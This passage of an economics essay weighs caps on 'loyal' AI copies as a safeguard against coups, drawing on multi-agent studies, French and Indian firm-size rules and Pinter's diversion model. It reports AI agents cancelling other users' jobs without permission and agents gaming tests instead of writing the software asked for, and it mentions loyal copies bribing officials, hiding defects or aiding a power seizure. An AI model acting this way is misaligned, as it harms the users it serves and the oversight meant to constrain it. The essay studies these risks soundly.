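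Because the budget was fixed, these results show the effect of dividing computing power among more copies, not the effect of adding more. They still help in choosing what to cap. A limit on the number of copies would not reduce performance on the planning game, because one copy does best there. A limit on total working time would let the principal use a single fast copy for planning and a slower team for the financial analysis.

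Coordination gets harder as teams grow. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave teams of 1 to 32 agents eight web-development jobs, such as building an online shop. The title refers to an old finding in software engineering that adding people to a project can slow it down. Tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose. A team of eight has 28 pairs of agents that might need to talk to each other, and a team of 32 has 496.

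Wu and colleagues found that each agent used the fewest tokens in a team of eight, but a larger team might still produce better software or finish sooner. They also tried giving agents specialised roles and sending most messages through a coordinator. This produced software about as good as other methods did, with a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

The two Fermat projects give a very rough value for λ. If the September team had about 50 agents, the November team was 20 times as large and finished about nine times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.74. The true value is probably lower, because the November team had a newer model and a head start. If λ were 0.74, a team cut to a tenth of its size would take more than five times as long.

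Proof writing may suit large teams unusually well, because a computer can check the results. In most work, people still do some of the later steps. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, including agents that work alone, raised the number of recorded code changes by 180 per cent, the number of projects by 50 per cent and the number of finished releases by 30 per cent.

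Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing the code and managing the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With that elasticity, and assuming that the two count equally, output at one stage of production is:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

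Here A is the AI's output and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21 per cent. If A rises tenfold, Y rises by 26 per cent, and further increases in A add almost nothing. A cap that cut the AI's output from 10 to 2 would therefore reduce Y by only about 4 per cent.

The figures come mainly from public projects, so they may not apply to software that companies write for themselves. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had grown in four app marketplaces, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not. If a cap reduced the number of releases, users might therefore lose less than the fall in releases suggests.

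A principal could remove the bottleneck by giving the reviewers' jobs to copies as well, and a cap would then reduce output by more. But someone who reviews a release can also refuse to approve it. In a ministry or an army, part of the output lost under a cap is lost by keeping people who can refuse.

### When every principal has a separate agent

In the simple model, moving work to other principals doesn't reduce productivity. It may do so if their copies have to share something. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group of users with a team of agents, one per user. It used 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging code before a deadline.

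In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a budget too small for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they couldn't. The gap was smaller in the code queue, where the coordinator achieved 92 per cent and the separate agents 81 per cent.

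Larger teams often failed because most of the agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 66 to 10 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. The GPT and Qwen models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a team with a high total score may still have treated some users badly.

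These results probably overstate what a cap would lose, because they compare one agent with many, and a principal with a thousand copies has to coordinate them too. Paliskara and colleagues also found effective remedies. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with the coordinator's 84.3. For the computing budget, adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. When told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

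An advisory lead would suit a society with a cap, since each principal would still control its own copies. In another version of the experiment, only the lead had the tools to change jobs. If such a lead directed the copies of a hundred principals, whoever controlled the lead would control all those copies, and the aggregation rule would have to count them as one principal's.

### Size limits on firms in France and India

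Governments have long imposed rules that depend on a firm's size. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and report detailed information about its staff to the government. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated the cost of these rules using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

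Without such rules, the number of firms normally declines smoothly as size increases. In France, there were more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer just above. Twelve per cent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47. Garicano and colleagues used the size of the distortion to estimate what the rules cost. In their model, a firm's output is its manager's ability multiplied by the number of workers raised to the power 0.8, which is nearly the same formula as N^λ.

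They found that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The total loss was 3.4 per cent of GDP with rigid wages, or 1.3 per cent if wages could adjust freely. Nearly all of the 1.3 per cent was the cost of complying, such as staff time and lawyers. Only 0.02 per cent was output lost because workers were in the wrong firms. The loss was larger with rigid wages mainly because about 140,000 people were out of work instead of moving to another employer.

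This resembles the effect of reassignment in the simple model. A size limit reduces output only slightly when displaced workers find other jobs, but much more when they stay idle. Hardware can move to another principal faster than a worker can change jobs, so copies seem closer to the first case, as long as the other principals aren't also at their caps. But a French firm can pass the threshold if it accepts the cost, and the best-managed firms still grow large. A hard cap would hold the most capable principals to the same number of copies as everyone else, so the 0.02 per cent figure is probably too low for such a cap.

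The French figures may also be wrong because some firms lied about their size. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* compared the headcounts employers declare on tax documents with headcounts rebuilt from individual workers' social security records. The peak at 49 appears only in the declared headcounts. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) likewise conclude that a significant share of firms under-report on purpose.

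Garicano and colleagues considered whether firms were hiding employees and thought it unlikely to matter much, because France had 2,190 inspectors and heavy penalties. They also found that employees worked about 3.6 per cent more hours in firms just below the threshold, which suggests that some firms really were avoiding new hires. The social security records are the better evidence on how many people a firm employs, so the true economic cost is probably lower than the estimate. This is less encouraging for a cap on copies, because if a firm can hide its fiftieth employee, who has a contract and a pension, a principal can surely try to hide a copy.

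Thresholds can also discourage new ideas, because a firm that doesn't want to grow has less reason to improve. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) estimates that the French rules reduce innovation by about 5.4 per cent. The loss is in small improvements rather than radical breakthroughs, perhaps because firms will cross the threshold only if the gain is large enough.

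India's limits were closer to a hard cap. From 1967 the government reserved certain products for small manufacturers, and by 1996 the list had more than 1,000 entries. By 1999, a business making reserved products could generally own no more than 10 million rupees' worth of plant and machinery, roughly $230,000 at the time. Large firms that already made a reserved product could continue, but they could increase output only if they exported most of the increase.

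India removed products from the list between 1997 and 2015. In *In With the Big, Out With the Small*, Martin, Nataraj and Harrison (2017) compared factories before and after their products came off the list, using data from 2000 to 2007. Factories that moved into a newly opened product increased output by about 26 per cent and output per worker by about 20 per cent. Factories already making the product shrank slightly on average, although those the ceiling had held back grew. Employment rose faster in districts with more of the affected industries, by about 6 per cent for the average change in exposure.

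Martin and colleagues also cite a simulation by García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas, in which ending the policy raised manufacturing output per worker by nearly 7 per cent. The policy may also have lowered product quality. Pahurkar (2025), in *Removing Small-Scale Reservations And Quality Upgradation*, found that existing producers, mainly the large and productive ones, made better products once the reservations ended.

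India's experience is a good warning against capping all copies at a low number. The ceiling applied to ordinary production, and in 2000 about a quarter of the factories surveyed made at least one reserved product. It also gave large firms already in the market an advantage over anyone who wanted to compete at that scale. A cap on loyal copies alone would leave principals free to expand with ordinary ones, while Indian manufacturers of reserved products had no equivalent option.

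### The loyalty premium

If a principal can replace loyal copies with ordinary ones, the cap reduces output only by the *loyalty premium* for each copy replaced. The premium is how much more a loyal copy produces than the best copy available without a licence.

Suppose a principal has 1,000,000 loyal copies that produce 100 units each, and an unlicensed copy produces 95. A cap of 100,000 forces the principal to replace the other 900,000 with unlicensed ones. Total output falls 4.5 per cent, from 100 million units to 95.5 million. This assumes that the copies' outputs add up. If they all work on one project with a λ of 0.5, the loss is about 2.3 per cent.

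The loss cannot exceed the premium, however low the cap. If the cap were 100 loyal copies instead of 100,000, the principal would replace almost all of them with ordinary copies and lose just under 5 per cent. A regulator worried about coups could therefore set a very low cap without much economic damage, provided ordinary copies can do the work.

No published measurement of the premium seems to exist. It could arise partly because ordinary agents waste some of their owner's resources, which *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) calls diversion. For example, an agent might spend computing power on passing a test without writing the software its owner wanted. Pinter, of the Bank for International Settlements, asked four language models what share of capacity a typical firm's agents would divert if there were no shared risk. Their central estimates ranged from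 1 to 6.5 per cent.

Those answers are guesses by language models, so they are very weak evidence. If they are about right, and loyalty engineering would stop all diversion, the premium from this source would be at most a few per cent. But developers could also reduce diversion by training agents to do honest work for whoever employs them, which wouldn't need a licence. That would shrink the premium, which is a loyal copy's advantage over the best unlicensed one.

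Another part of the premium might come from acts that an ordinary copy refuses. A loyal copy that bribes an official or hides a safety defect may earn its principal more money, but society loses nothing if a cap prevents that.

The premium could be much larger in a few jobs. An unlicensed robot might be almost useless as a dissident's bodyguard, because it would obey any official order. Caps on loyal guards and confidential secretaries should be high enough to cover people like her, even if the caps are low for everyone else.

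All these calculations assume that a regulator can tell loyal copies from ordinary ones. If it can't and has to cap them all, the principal has no substitutes for the copies it loses. A cap that leaves a tenth of the copies could then reduce an indivisible project's output by 68 per cent instead of 2.3 per cent. A good test for loyalty may therefore be worth far more to the economy than a carefully chosen cap.

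### Would one large holder be more careful?

An economist could object that dividing copies among many principals makes each principal careless about shared risks. Pinter's model gives this some support. When agents divert computing power, they raise the chance of a loss that damages every firm, for example by disrupting a service that many firms rely on. A small firm's agent treats that chance as fixed. A controller that directs the agents of many firms knows that diversion anywhere in its group threatens all its clients' income, so it has more reason to keep the agents working properly.

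But size also has the opposite effect. When AI does more useful work, firms want more human workers alongside it, and wages rise. A large controller notices that diversion keeps its clients' wage bills down, so diversion costs it less than it would cost a small firm's agent. In the model, each agent compares its reward for diverting a little more capacity with the profit its firm would lose. For a controller with a share α of all firms, the lost profit is multiplied by:

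1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ

A higher value means less diversion. The term ℓα is the wage effect, where ℓ measures how strongly output depends on labour. The last term is the effect of shared risk, where a is the amount of useful AI work, γ measures how strongly output depends on that work, and e is how fast expected income falls as diversion rises. Concentration reduces diversion only if the last term is larger than ℓα.

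Pinter concludes that putting more firms under one controller can raise or lower diversion. If the language models' central guesses about the chance and size of a common loss are right, the risk effect is at most about a quarter of the wage effect. Concentration would make diversion slightly worse, so a cap that split up the largest holders would not increase it. This could change if one accident could destroy a large part of the economy.

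In the one-industry version of the model, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off, because firms invest without counting the risk they impose on each other. With two industries, a cut in the wrong industry can make people worse off. The gains are tiny. In Pinter's numerical example, charging both industries an extra tenth of the cost of new capacity is worth as much as a 0.047 per cent rise in consumption.

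The model covers accidents that hurt the controller's own clients along with everyone else. A principal who uses loyal copies to seize power expects to gain from the harm to others, so more copies would give that principal no reason to be careful.
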